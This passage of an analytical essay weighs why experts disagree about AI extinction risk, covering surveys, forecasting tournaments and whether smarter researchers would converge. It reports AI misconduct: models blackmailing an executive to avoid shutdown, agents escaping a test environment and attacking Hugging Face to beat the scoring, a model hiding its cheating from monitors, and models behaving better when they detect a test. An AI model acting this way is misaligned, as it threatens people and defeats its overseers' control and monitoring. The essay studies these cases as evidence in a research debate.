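The two rows for machine-learning researchers are hard to reconcile. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can presumably take over every occupation, yet the median dates are 56 years apart. AI Impacts isn't sure why. The wording of the questions could therefore explain some of the apparent disagreement between groups. It probably doesn't explain all of the 17-year gap between the safety leaders and the panel's experts, since only the safety leaders' question included manual jobs.

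Experts on the panel also disagree with one another. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that in 2025 a quarter of them gave an 81% chance that by 2040 AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous mathematics problems, while another quarter gave only 30%. One of those problems is the Riemann hypothesis, and Alpöge's proof of it may have settled the question well before the deadline, depending on whether a proof that a mathematician found with an AI model counts. The proof gives forecasters quick, clear feedback about what AI can do, but almost no evidence about whether people can control it.

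### Estimates of the danger

The machine-learning researchers gave a median estimate of 10%, up from 5% in 2023, for the chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The average was about 18%, because a minority gave much higher figures. A quarter of the researchers gave at least 25%.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suggested that the 2023 round leaned towards alarm. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods points out that four wordings of the extinction question produced similar answers. That is some defence, but all four wordings asked for a percentage. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public about human extinction by 2100, the median was 5% if they answered in percentages and 750,000 times smaller if they completed the phrase "1 in …". People who have never thought about a tiny probability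 may write down a small round number.

The estimates depend even more on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports answers to almost the same question from the audience of a public event on AI risk at Harvard. Before the event began, the average was 50.5%, about three times that of the machine-learning researchers in 2023. People who expect a catastrophe are more likely to attend such an event.

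The figures individual researchers give journalists are harder still to compare. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists several from people who have worked at the leading companies. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within ten years at more than 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50% but gave no time frame. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years, assuming no regulation and no coordinated slowdown. Hubinger and Williams might disagree less than they appear to if Hubinger expects governments to step in.

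*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025. The experts thought that, if nothing changed, 18 of 24 risks from AI each had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. But a loss of $100 billion was enough to count as catastrophic, so even someone who doubts that AI will cause human extinction could easily expect a catastrophe in this sense.

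Even a question that looks precise can be unclear. A commenter on *Community polls on alignment controversies II*, a set of forum polls, wrote that his answers could change from strong disagreement to strong agreement depending on how the terms were defined.

### Paying people to change each other's minds

Surveys don't show what happens when people with different views argue at length. The Forecasting Research Institute studied this in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. It recruited 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on dangers such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. They made forecasts alone, discussed them in teams, and then saw another team's forecasts and reasoning. The organisers offered prizes for accuracy and for persuasive explanations. Because forecasts reaching as far as 2100 couldn't be checked in time to award the prizes, the organisers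 scored long-range forecasts partly by how well participants predicted other people's answers.

After four months, the median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median expert put it at 3%. Neither group persuaded the other to change its long-term estimates much, according to the You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

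One possible explanation was that the participants had covered too many subjects to discuss AI properly. The Forecasting Research Institute therefore ran an adversarial collaboration on AI alone in April and May 2023. (Consciousness researchers used the same approach to test their rival theories.) It published *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* in 2024. Eleven "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters, worked for eight weeks with eleven "concerned" experts. Staff at the project's funder and others in the effective altruism movement had recommended the concerned experts. Both groups read background material, argued online and in video calls, and looked for possible events before 2030 that would change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31.

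They were forecasting an "existential catastrophe", which meant either extinction or a collapse that would keep the human population below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. A future in which AI rules a large and comfortable human population would not count.

| Group | Median estimate at the start | Median estimate at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
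| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

The gap shrank by about a fifth, but many participants did not attribute their changes to arguments they had heard during the project.

The concerned group and the sceptics could each summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to have been the problem. They also largely agreed about how capable AI would become, with both giving roughly a 90% chance that it would exceed human cognitive performance in over 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100. They disagreed about what would follow. The median concerned participant expected that in 2045 AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. The sceptics gave a 30% chance of some very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years and the concerned group gave 40%, though these outcomes included severe unhappiness as well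 as extinction.

The institute traces much of the split to different priors. Sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while concerned participants started from the fact that the arrival of humans drove many less intelligent species to extinction. Both sides may therefore be reasoning well. The concerned group was also more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with many steps.

Learning whether the events they identified as most informative had happened would not bring participants much closer to agreement. One of the most informative questions was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI system had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute calculated that learning the answer would close about 1.2 points of the 22.7-percentage-point gap between the median pair of opponents.

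However, measuring the gap in percentage points can hide some convergence. Suppose that if METR found such abilities, a sceptic would move from 0.1% to 1.3% and a concerned expert from 20% to 25%. The gap would grow from 19.9 points to 23.7, but the concerned expert's estimate would go from 200 times the sceptic's to about 19 times. For someone deciding whether to buy insurance against a disaster, the thirteenfold rise in the sceptic's estimate is probably the more important change.

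*Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025), a journal article on the project, describes it as an exploration of the limits of adversarial collaboration. The project had 22 participants, and the organisers picked them because they disagreed strongly, so it can't show how experts in general respond to argument. But the result is hard to blame on laziness or ignorance.

### Does short-term accuracy show whom to trust?

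If people who forecast AI progress well also tended to agree about the danger, outsiders would have a reason to prefer their view. In September 2025 the institute checked the 2022 tournament forecasts that had come due. Superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the results AI systems achieved on a set of benchmarks. Experts had given about 25%, which was better but still far too low.

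However, the institute found no clear relationship between participants' short-term accuracy and their estimates of existential risk. Someone can correctly predict that AI will soon win mathematics competitions and still be wrong about whether it will act against its developers. The test was also limited because it covered only three years.

Members of the newer panel have moved a little closer together. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, they estimated how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where credit cards are at 7 and electricity is at 8. The average expert estimate rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the average superforecaster estimate from 7.50 to 7.89, roughly halving the gap between the groups. Superforecasters, who had underestimated AI progress most in the earlier tournament, moved furthest, as one would expect if they were learning from feedback. However, the question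 was about AI's importance, not its danger.

### The main camps and their reasons

Eliezer Yudkowsky expects misaligned superhuman AI to kill everyone. He argues that developers can't be sure what goals a system acquires, because training rewards its behaviour rather than its goals. Similarly, evolution selected humans for having descendants, yet humans invented contraception. A sufficiently capable system with the wrong goals would strategically behave well until nobody could stop it. Good behaviour in tests would then be weak evidence of good goals, and, as Benson-Tilsen also argues, developers would have no chance to try again after the first serious failure.

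Paul Christiano, who led alignment work at OpenAI before founding his own research organisation, answered Yudkowsky point by point in 2022. He agreed that an AI takeover was a serious possibility and that the field was not on track to prevent one. But he expected capabilities to grow gradually enough for researchers to learn from failures in weaker systems. He also thought that AI could do much of the alignment research before it became dangerous, since checking an idea is usually easier than having it. Yudkowsky thinks an AI that could do this research would already be dangerous, and that people can't reliably tell a good alignment proposal from a bad one. In 2023 Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%.

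Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree mainly about feedback. Christiano expects alignment researchers to get a good deal of it before the stakes become extreme, while Yudkowsky expects the important feedback to come too late.

Christiano and Yudkowsky did find one prediction on which they differed. Christiano gave AI an 8% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%. AI systems reached the gold standard in July 2025, nearly four years later. Using 16% for Yudkowsky's forecast, Bayes' rule doubles the odds in favour of his general view of AI progress, so an observer who had found the two views equally credible should now give his about 67%. This is a modest change, and the bet didn't concern alignment.

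A third camp thinks both men exaggerate the danger. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has long put the risk of an AI catastrophe near zero. He doubts that language models will lead to human-level intelligence and thinks engineers can build safe objectives into the systems that do. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, leaving time for ordinary safety measures.

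*Why They Disagree*, an analysis of debates on the Lex Fridman podcast, sorts the two sides' premises into definitions, facts, causes and moral claims. It traces their disagreement about existential risk mainly to causal premises about whether a complex system behaves as its designers intend or develops behaviour of its own. More intelligence or better experiments could in principle help resolve a causal disagreement, so there is more hope of agreement than if the two sides' values clashed.

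### What the behaviour of current models shows

In 2025 these camps had more experiments to argue about. Anthropic gave AI models control of e-mail at a fictional company, and the e-mails showed that an executive planned to shut the models down and was having an affair. Many of the models threatened to expose him, and Claude Opus 4 made this threat in 96% of runs of one version of the experiment.

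People who share Yudkowsky's outlook saw the blackmail experiments as confirmation that training produces unwanted goals. Those closer to Christiano saw them as the early feedback they had hoped for. Sceptics replied that the researchers had written a story in which blackmail was the obvious next step. Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute compared some of this research to the 1970s studies that claimed to have taught apes language. They argued that both relied too much on anecdotes, lacked proper controls, and described behaviour in terms that assumed human-like motives.

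The experiment could not settle much because each camp could have predicted its result. Suppose you think there is a 90% chance that models would resort to blackmail in such a scenario if alignment is very hard, and an 80% chance if it is fairly easy. Seeing the blackmail then multiplies your odds that alignment is very hard by only 1.125. A more informative test would need a situation in which a model with good goals would almost never misbehave, and both sides would have to agree on that beforehand.

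Some opponents have written down what they agree on. In 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors released *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems automate AI research and become vastly superhuman within a few years. Later that year, several of them published a joint statement with Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that alignment is unsolved, that AI should not control critical systems, and that companies should be more transparent. They also agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until it reached a strong form of general intelligence, and that such a system would not be normal if it arrived and spread in the near future.

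The last of these points is conditional, like many that philosophers agree on, and the two groups of authors still disagreed about how likely the condition was to hold. But agreement about a conditional can be useful, because the same events should then alarm both groups, and a government can prepare for those events without taking a side.

### Did the events of 2026 bring agreement?

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from an isolated test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 joined the attack, mainly to find out how the test was scored and to beat it.

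Sceptics in the adversarial collaboration had said that real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would move them more than theory. The agent that broke into a company to get a better test score was a real demonstration, though it can still be interpreted in more than one way. The agent was clearly not doing what its developers wanted, but that doesn't show that it seeks power for its own sake.

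The large surveys cannot show whether the attack changed expert opinion, because AI Impacts collected its answers in 2024 and the forecasting panel finished in May 2026. The publication Cybernews ran a small poll afterwards, from 1 to 9 October. Nearly 40% of its 103 researchers wanted the development of the most advanced systems to slow down, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), apparently describing the same poll, reports that more than half favoured either slowing or stopping. With 103 respondents, these figures have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, and there is no earlier round to compare them with.

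The poll's respondents were divided on other questions. About 22% said that artificial general intelligence already exists, and 52% said that reaching it requires a fundamental breakthrough. Thirty percent found it very plausible that a self-improving system could pose a major risk to humanity within five years, 33% found it somewhat plausible and 8% not at all plausible.

Prominent researchers became more outspoken. In September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the companies of gambling with people's lives. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes Christiano as seeing "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Also in September, Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, said a 10% chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade was not unreasonable. He and Yoshua Bengio also wrote a paper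 with Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic.

Agreement between academics and company leaders is some evidence that the danger is real, since the companies have commercial reasons to play it down. But Hinton, Bengio and Christiano had all been worried for years, so their statements are weak evidence that anyone changed camps. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) reports that the experts it profiles disagree on the odds but agree that the race is moving faster than the plans for controlling these systems.

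Opinions shifted most clearly on the pace of development, which was also the subject of the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for the industry to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said he was right. LeCun and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta were among those who still disagreed. Opinions on pace need to be treated separately from opinions on capabilities. For example, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, doubts that these models will lead to general intelligence, yet he signed a 2023 letter that called for a pause.

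It isn't clear how far this movement extends beyond prominent figures. When AI Impacts asked machine-learning researchers in 2024 what global pace of AI progress would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% chose a faster one, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one. Their pairwise disagreement is 0.66, almost the highest possible with three answers. They agreed much more about safety research, with 72% wanting more of it.

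People who support slower AI development can still want incompatible things. Yudkowsky wants companies to stop building more capable systems, while Amodei runs a company that builds them. Someone who expects AI to solve alignment needs development to continue at least until AI can do the research, and Yudkowsky thinks that is too late. If they all agreed to slow down, they would have more time but would still have to decide which research to do.

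People who see similar danger also disagree about what to do about it. SMARTmania describes interviews with current and former employees of the leading companies, whom the non-profit Palisade Research found mostly through its own contacts. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of extinction at 10% or more and stays because he believes his work reduces it. Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic because he thinks AI development needs real government oversight. Irving, whose estimate is about 50%, considers Amodei's proposal too weak. He thinks the companies exaggerate how much they depend on one another's cooperation and that any of them could stop on its own.

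## Whether more intelligent alignment researchers would converge

Yudkowsky and Soares don't directly discuss whether amplified researchers would agree with one another. They claim such people might stop fooling themselves, and if that is right, a good deal of agreement would follow.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare alignment with alchemy. Someone who only feels that they understand how to turn lead into gold ought to notice that this differs from the knowledge of a nuclear physicist, who can explain how to do it, but the alchemists didn't notice. Later scientists have also held on to pet theories long after the evidence turned against them. Yudkowsky and Soares blame this on a lack of care and self-awareness, and deny that it is a law of nature. In their view, people one or two steps beyond Albert Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann might catch themselves rationalising, and might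 reach the point where the ideas they expected to work did work. Such people would still make plenty of mistakes, but would no longer be systematically overconfident in difficult new fields.

Suppose a researcher announces that her solution to alignment works and that the rival ones would fail, and that such announcements are right with probability r. Announcements that exclude each other can't both be right, so for any two researchers who make them,

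chance that they contradict each other ≤ 2 × (1 − r)

The limit is 80% when r is 0.6, which leaves plenty of room for camps, but 2% when r is 0.99. People as reliable as Yudkowsky and Soares hope for could therefore hardly split into confident camps.

Reliable researchers could, however, avoid contradicting each other by not announcing any solutions. They might all see that nobody had a solution yet and still disagree about which approach deserved the next ten years of work. Recognizing that they had no solution would still be useful, because it would give them a strong reason not to build the system.

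Weather forecasters learn how reliable they are from feedback, but Yudkowsky and Soares's plan requires alignment researchers to learn this mostly through greater intelligence. The evidence from students is discouraging, because their intelligence barely affects how much they favour their own side. That evidence doesn't extend, however, to people as able as the researchers the plan requires.

### Einstein before the tests

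Yudkowsky and Soares use Einstein to show that a person can find the truth with little data. He worked out general relativity decades before anyone could compare clocks on satellites with clocks on the ground. He had some evidence, but much less than most scientists would have needed.

In 1913 Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann published a version of general relativity with the wrong equations. Einstein defended it for about two years, and even argued that equations of the right kind were impossible. The 1913 version explained less than half of the discrepancy in Mercury's orbit, which he later gave as one of his reasons for dropping it. The equations he found in November 1915 explained all of it. Einstein's exceptional ability didn't prevent the mistake, and an old astronomical measurement helped him correct it.

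Einstein's colleagues did not agree with him about general relativity before it was tested. Gunnar Nordström, a Finnish physicist, had a rival theory of gravity in which the Sun does not bend starlight. General relativity became widely accepted only after British astronomers measured the bending during an eclipse in 1919, and some physicists held out for years. When Einstein received the Nobel Prize for 1921, the committee cited his work on the photoelectric effect and left relativity out. The example shows that one person can be right early, but not that a community can recognise who that person is before the results come in.

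A defender could reply that the community was less able than Einstein, and that a community of people as able as him would have agreed in 1915. History offers only small tests of this, but one involves Einstein and von Neumann, whom Yudkowsky and Soares chose as their benchmark. Einstein thought quantum mechanics was incomplete and that a deeper theory would restore definite properties to particles. In 1932 von Neumann published what he took to be a proof that no theory with such hidden properties could reproduce the predictions of quantum mechanics. Pilot-wave theory does reproduce them, so the proof didn't establish what people thought it did. The philosopher Grete Hermann identified the weak assumption in 1935, but hardly anyone noticed for decades. Einstein was also wrong, about local realism.

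Einstein and von Neumann also disagreed about how to handle a dangerous new technology, nuclear weapons. After the Second World War, von Neumann favoured a preventive attack on the Soviet Union before it could build a nuclear arsenal. Einstein campaigned for a world government, and in 1955 he signed a manifesto urging governments to give up war. Their values and life histories differed as well as their forecasts, and two men are a tiny sample. Yudkowsky and Soares are also talking about people more intelligent than either man. Still, anyone who expects people somewhat more intelligent than Einstein to agree has to explain why he and von Neumann showed so little sign of agreement.

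### Many people seeing the same danger

Benson-Tilsen hopes that many people with amplified intelligence would recognise the danger for themselves. This is easier to achieve, because they wouldn't have to agree on a solution.

Benson-Tilsen thinks more intelligent researchers would converge because they find it easier to see where things lead. Someone who has been familiar with exponential growth since childhood can look at the first thousand cases of a pandemic and quickly tell how soon to worry. He accepts that very clever people can talk themselves into false beliefs, but he thinks this is harder for them when a danger feels near and concrete. How concrete it feels depends on what they understand. For example, people who know how viruses spread are afraid of a used needle even though they can't see the virus.

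Greater intelligence could plausibly bring agreement about dangers that follow from well-established facts, such as infection from a needle. But whether a superhuman AI would turn on its makers depends on premises that able people dispute, and people who start from different premises will reach different conclusions even if they reason better. In the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration, participants who understood each other's arguments still gave estimates of AI risk that differed by more than a hundredfold.

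Independent judgement may also be scarcer than Benson-Tilsen expects. He lists Yudkowsky's recommendation among his own reasons for favouring amplification. The blog post *The problem of graceful deference* contains a similar admission. Its writer was working on decision theory in 2016 and would explain to people how the subject might eventually help to control an AI's values. He now wishes he had said that he was doing it mainly because Yudkowsky was, and because it seemed interesting and he knew mathematics. He suspects that Yudkowsky's early influence led the whole group to put too much into technical research. If amplified children grew up reading the same few writers, a thousand of them could agree without having judged independently.

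### Benson-Tilsen's case against himself

In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen collects reasons why amplification might make an AI catastrophe more likely. He thinks many are false or misleading as he states them, though some give him pause. Most concern the speed of AI development, but several are relevant to whether amplified researchers would agree.

The first is poor feedback. People working to make AI more capable can run many experiments and quickly see what works. The most important alignment problems, on this argument, appear only in systems that don't exist yet, so experiments on current systems reveal little. Progress often means learning what cannot work. Benson-Tilsen compares this to an open question in computer science, whether every problem whose answers are easy to check is also easy to solve. Researchers have proved that whole families of methods can't settle it, and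 a newcomer who doesn't know this will probably waste years on one of those methods.

The comparison gives more reason to hope for agreement than he suggests. Computer scientists accept those negative results, and philosophers also agree more readily on what fails than on what is true. Amplified alignment researchers might well converge on a long list of approaches that don't work, which would leave them less to disagree about.

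His next reason is that alignment depends on traits less closely tied to IQ than technical problem-solving is. He mentions patience, humility about one's own ideas, and the habit of looking for ways a design could fail. These may limit how much raw ability can achieve, much as the slowest part of a computer program limits the gain from a faster processor. If a fraction f of the work depends on problem-solving and people become s times faster at it,

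overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − f + f ÷ s)

If half the work depends on problem-solving and people do that half ten times faster, the whole job goes only 1.8 times faster. Even unlimited ability could at most double the speed. If researchers stay divided because they won't look for flaws in their own ideas, amplifying their intelligence would mainly give them more ideas.

He also worries about a large first cohort who know each other and think alike. Its members might make the same mistakes, check each other less, and become overconfident because nobody around them was cleverer. Outsiders might trust them too much. Their closeness and similarity would lead them to agree whether or not they were right, which is the opposite of the effect of poor feedback.

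### The able people who ignore the problem

A commenter on Benson-Tilsen's post argued that the experiment has in effect already taken place. The commenter estimated that about 11 million people are more intelligent than someone with an IQ of 145, and that nearly all of them, including the mathematician Terence Tao, aren't trying to do anything about the danger from AI. Ten years ago one could say they had never thought about it, but the commenter concluded that strategic competence now seems to have surprisingly little to do with intelligence, so amplifying intelligence wouldn't supply what humanity most lacks and might create harder strategic problems.

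Another reader objected that the population figure assumes a worldwide average IQ of 100, an average test makers set using rich, healthy countries. With an average of 90, the number of people above 145 falls to about one million, because a small shift in the average greatly changes the numbers at the extremes. The commenter, who had taken the first figure from an AI model, then got 7.5 million from a rough regional breakdown, with 6.1 million of them in East Asia. Other AI models' answers suggested that the average assumed for China might be too high, and lowering it reduced the East Asian figure to between 4.5 and 5.5 million. None of these numbers is very reliable, because national averages depend heavily on who took the tests.

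The argument hardly depends on these figures, because almost none of one million people would be as striking as almost none of 11 million. Its weakness is that it lacks a comparison with less able people. Suppose, for illustration, that 2,000 people work on the danger from AI and that 500 of them are among the 7 million people with an IQ above 145. Then one in 14,000 of the very able works on it, compared with about one in 5.5 million of everybody else. Almost nobody in either group would work on it, but the very able would be nearly 400 times as likely to do so. Part of that difference would come from employers who want able researchers, but the example shows that the commenter's observation is compatible with a strong link between intelligence and concern.

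People who do nothing about a danger may believe it is real but think somebody else is better placed to help, or they may never have studied the arguments closely, so their inaction doesn't show that they disbelieve in it. The observation does show that if many people were raised to an IQ of 145, nearly all of them would do other things. Benson-Tilsen's near-unanimous warning would require people to study the question and speak up.

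Someone tentatively replied to the commenter that it was a good question, that amplification would probably still be very valuable, and that other traits and a healthy intellectual environment for amplified children would also matter a great deal. The respondent gave little weight to the commenter's own IQ because people's reports about their talents are hard to evaluate.

Wei Dai makes a related argument from his own career in *Trying to understand my own cognitive edge*. Dai, a cryptographer, published one of the first descriptions of a cryptocurrency in 1998 and was early to call for a halt to AI development. His university entrance test corresponded to an IQ of about 135, though he suspects this is an underestimate, and he met many cryptographers who seemed much cleverer. He now suspects he saw some things before them because he was less overconfident and had no employer to please. He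 had learned to doubt himself while working in cryptography, where design flaws are hard to find but hard to deny once someone points them out. Dai favours intelligence amplification, but he writes that if overconfidence and institutional pressure can hold back people with much higher IQs for decades, amplification may not be enough unless people also reduce those distortions.

A successful man's explanation of his own success is weak evidence. One reader also replied that other traits are partly interchangeable with IQ. A therapist with an IQ of 155 and moderate empathy might do as well as one with an IQ of 130 and exceptional empathy, because the first can think of more hypotheses and test them faster. The reader also pointed out that if more people had very high IQs, more people would combine a high IQ with the other traits.

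Amplifying researchers' intelligence would increase the number who have both high intelligence and enough self-doubt, but not their share of highly intelligent researchers. If one person in a hundred has enough self-doubt, whatever their IQ, then about a hundred of 10,000 amplified researchers would have both traits. That might be enough to find a solution. But the other 9,900 would still be overconfident, and unless the hundred could demonstrate that they were right, an outsider would see a divided field.

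### Which questions have answers that people can check

Amplified researchers would probably agree on some alignment questions much sooner than on others. The table orders four of these questions by how much feedback researchers can get.

| Question | Feedback | What more ability could add | Prospect of convergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a method reduce a measured failure in present models? | Fast and repeatable | Better tests and explanations of why the method works | Good on the result, weaker on its meaning |
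| Does monitoring stay informative as models grow? | Some with each new generation of models | Ways to detect hidden reasoning | Fair, but perhaps too slow |
| Do methods hold for systems far abler than their overseers? | Very little before such systems exist | A theory that people can test on weaker systems | Poor without such a theory |
| Which values should the systems have? | None that all sides accept | Clearer options and fewer bad arguments | Poor on the values, better on how to choose |

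Researchers already agree on many results of the first kind. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, trained OpenAI's model o3 to consider a set of rules against deception before it acted. Covert misbehaviour in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model also remarked more often that it might be in a test, and the researchers found that this awareness made it behave better. People who accept both figures can therefore disagree about how much of the improvement would carry over to real use. Ten months later, AI agents from OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, so a large reduction in one measured failure had not prevented a different one. More capable researchers could help by designing tests that a model can't recognise.

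Monitoring often relies on the reasoning that models write out before they answer. OpenAI found in 2025 that when it penalised a model for writing about its plans to cheat, the model learned to cheat without mentioning it. That summer about forty researchers from rival companies, universities and safety organisations jointly warned that developers could easily lose this way of monitoring models. The researchers disagree about much else, but they agreed on this practical point, which had an experiment to support it. Monitoring had mixed results in the Hugging Face attack of July 2026, when investigators could work out afterwards what the agents had been trying to do, but nobody had stopped them in time.

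Researchers can measure such changes by planting faults. If a monitor catches 180 of 200 planted faults in one generation of models and 150 of 200 in the next, the decline is very unlikely to be due to chance. Opponents could still disagree about whether planted faults resemble real ones, and a few generations of models give only a few data points for predicting the next. They might not agree until after developers had built the model for which agreement mattered.

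Researchers have to use substitutes for systems far more capable than their overseers. In 2023 a team at OpenAI used a model about as capable as GPT-2 to supervise the much stronger GPT-4. On language tasks, GPT-4 then performed at about the level of GPT-3.5, well above its supervisor. This is encouraging, but GPT-4 had no apparent reason to mislead the weaker model. Someone who thinks a superhuman system would behave well until nobody could stop it could have predicted the same result, so the experiment barely tests that view.

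Yudkowsky and Soares's plan makes agreement harder to reach. They say that a large number of amplified researchers might need years or decades, and they call for a halt to frontier AI development, which would give those researchers time. During the halt, the researchers could keep studying existing models but would get no evidence from more capable ones, which are the systems they would disagree about. Geologists who argued over continental drift, by contrast, got new data from the sea floor.

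Amplified researchers might make up for this with theory. John Bell found a way to test a dispute about reality with laboratory measurements, and a good enough theory of intelligence might likewise imply something surprising about small systems that anyone could check. Greater ability would help most in finding such a theory, which is the best reason to think that Yudkowsky and Soares could be right. A mathematical proof would also help, but it would show only that a system is safe if it satisfies certain assumptions. Researchers could accept the proof and still disagree about whether a real machine satisfies those assumptions.

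### The values an aligned system should have

Dai thinks unsolved philosophical problems make alignment harder than most researchers recognise, and he sees this as another reason to halt AI development. One of these problems is in metaethics, the study of what moral claims are and whether any are true.

If moral truths exist regardless of what anyone wants, an AI that could discover them might have a reason to follow them even when its users wanted something else. If a person's real values are the ones they would hold after ideal reflection, the same might be true of an AI, and nobody could be sure that its real values would match ours. A researcher who takes either possibility seriously can't be certain that an AI should always serve human intentions, and so can't be certain what alignment research should aim at.

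Philosophers have not settled whether there are moral facts. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, 62% accepted or leaned towards moral realism, the view that there are, and 26% favoured anti-realism. More intelligence might not settle the question either. Dai describes philosophical debate as a tree of arguments, objections and replies that grows exponentially, and notes that philosophers who have read the same part of it come to very different conclusions. If every argument attracts three objections, the tenth round contains 59,049 objections. Someone who can read ten times as much as her colleagues gets only about two rounds further. Good judgement about which branches to ignore would help much more than fast reading, but people also disagree about which branches those are.

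An engineer could answer that none of this has to be settled first. Developers could have one system study moral philosophy but never act, and have others only carry out limited instructions. Researchers who disagree about moral realism can still agree that a system should shut down when its operators tell it to. This is a good answer to the problem of making a system do what people intend, but it postpones the question of what people should intend. Dai fears that humans would answer that question badly even with obedient AI advisers, which might produce convincing arguments faster than anyone could evaluate them. He thinks agreement would require a breakthrough in understanding how philosophy works that is convincing enough for everybody to accept.

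Amplified researchers who never agreed on values or on the best method might still agree on what to do next. Suppose three camps each give their own method a 60% chance of working and the other two methods 20% each. Everyone then thinks even the best plan has a 40% chance of ending in catastrophe. All three camps should oppose building the system, unless some of them would accept that risk. If Anyone Builds It's *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, which says that success is neither easy nor guaranteed, also suggests that amplified people who failed to solve alignment could help design treaties and regulations. Agreement that nobody is ready might be enough for that work.

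### Observations that would favour either side

Researchers could test parts of this before anyone is amplified, for example by asking current alignment researchers questions that will be settled within a year or two, such as whether a training method will still work on the next generation of models or how many planted faults a monitor will find. The organisers would measure participants' ability separately, then check whether the more able agreed with one another more than the less able did before the answers were known.

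If the more able half agreed more before the results arrived and were right, that would support Yudkowsky and Soares, since ability would have partly substituted for feedback. If both halves were equally divided until the results arrived and then agreed, feedback would look more important. The more able half might also agree more and be wrong, as Benson-Tilsen fears of a close-knit cohort. Alignment researchers vary less in ability than the public, so finding no difference would be weak evidence unless the study was large. Accuracy on such questions also might not carry over to the long-term danger, just as it did not in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament.

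Cryptography offers a more direct test of whether people who believe they have a solution actually have one. In 2016 the US standards agency NIST invited designs for encryption that even quantum computers couldn't break, and 69 entered the first round. One of them, SIKE, survived until 2022, when Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke it in about an hour on an ordinary computer. Specialists had studied the idea behind SIKE for eleven years, but they accepted the attack quickly because anyone could run it. In a future competition, researchers could measure the designers' ability, ask how confident they were, and wait to see which designs survived. If the ablest designers hardly ever vouched for a design that later failed, somewhat more able people might plausibly become as reliable as Yudkowsky and Soares hope. SIKE's designers were very able, so its failure is evidence against that reliability,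 though it is only one case.

To test the argument from indifferent geniuses, someone could pay a few hundred exceptionally able people with no settled view of AI to study the danger from it for a month. The organisers would pick them at random from, say, winners of mathematics and science prizes, divide them into groups with no contact between them, and give every group the best arguments from all the camps. A comparison group of ordinary graduates would do the same. Benson-Tilsen should expect most of the able groups to end the month alarmed, and to be alarmed more often than the comparison group. If they were as divided as today's experts, amplification might still produce better alignment research, but a government should not pay for it in the hope of unanimous advice.
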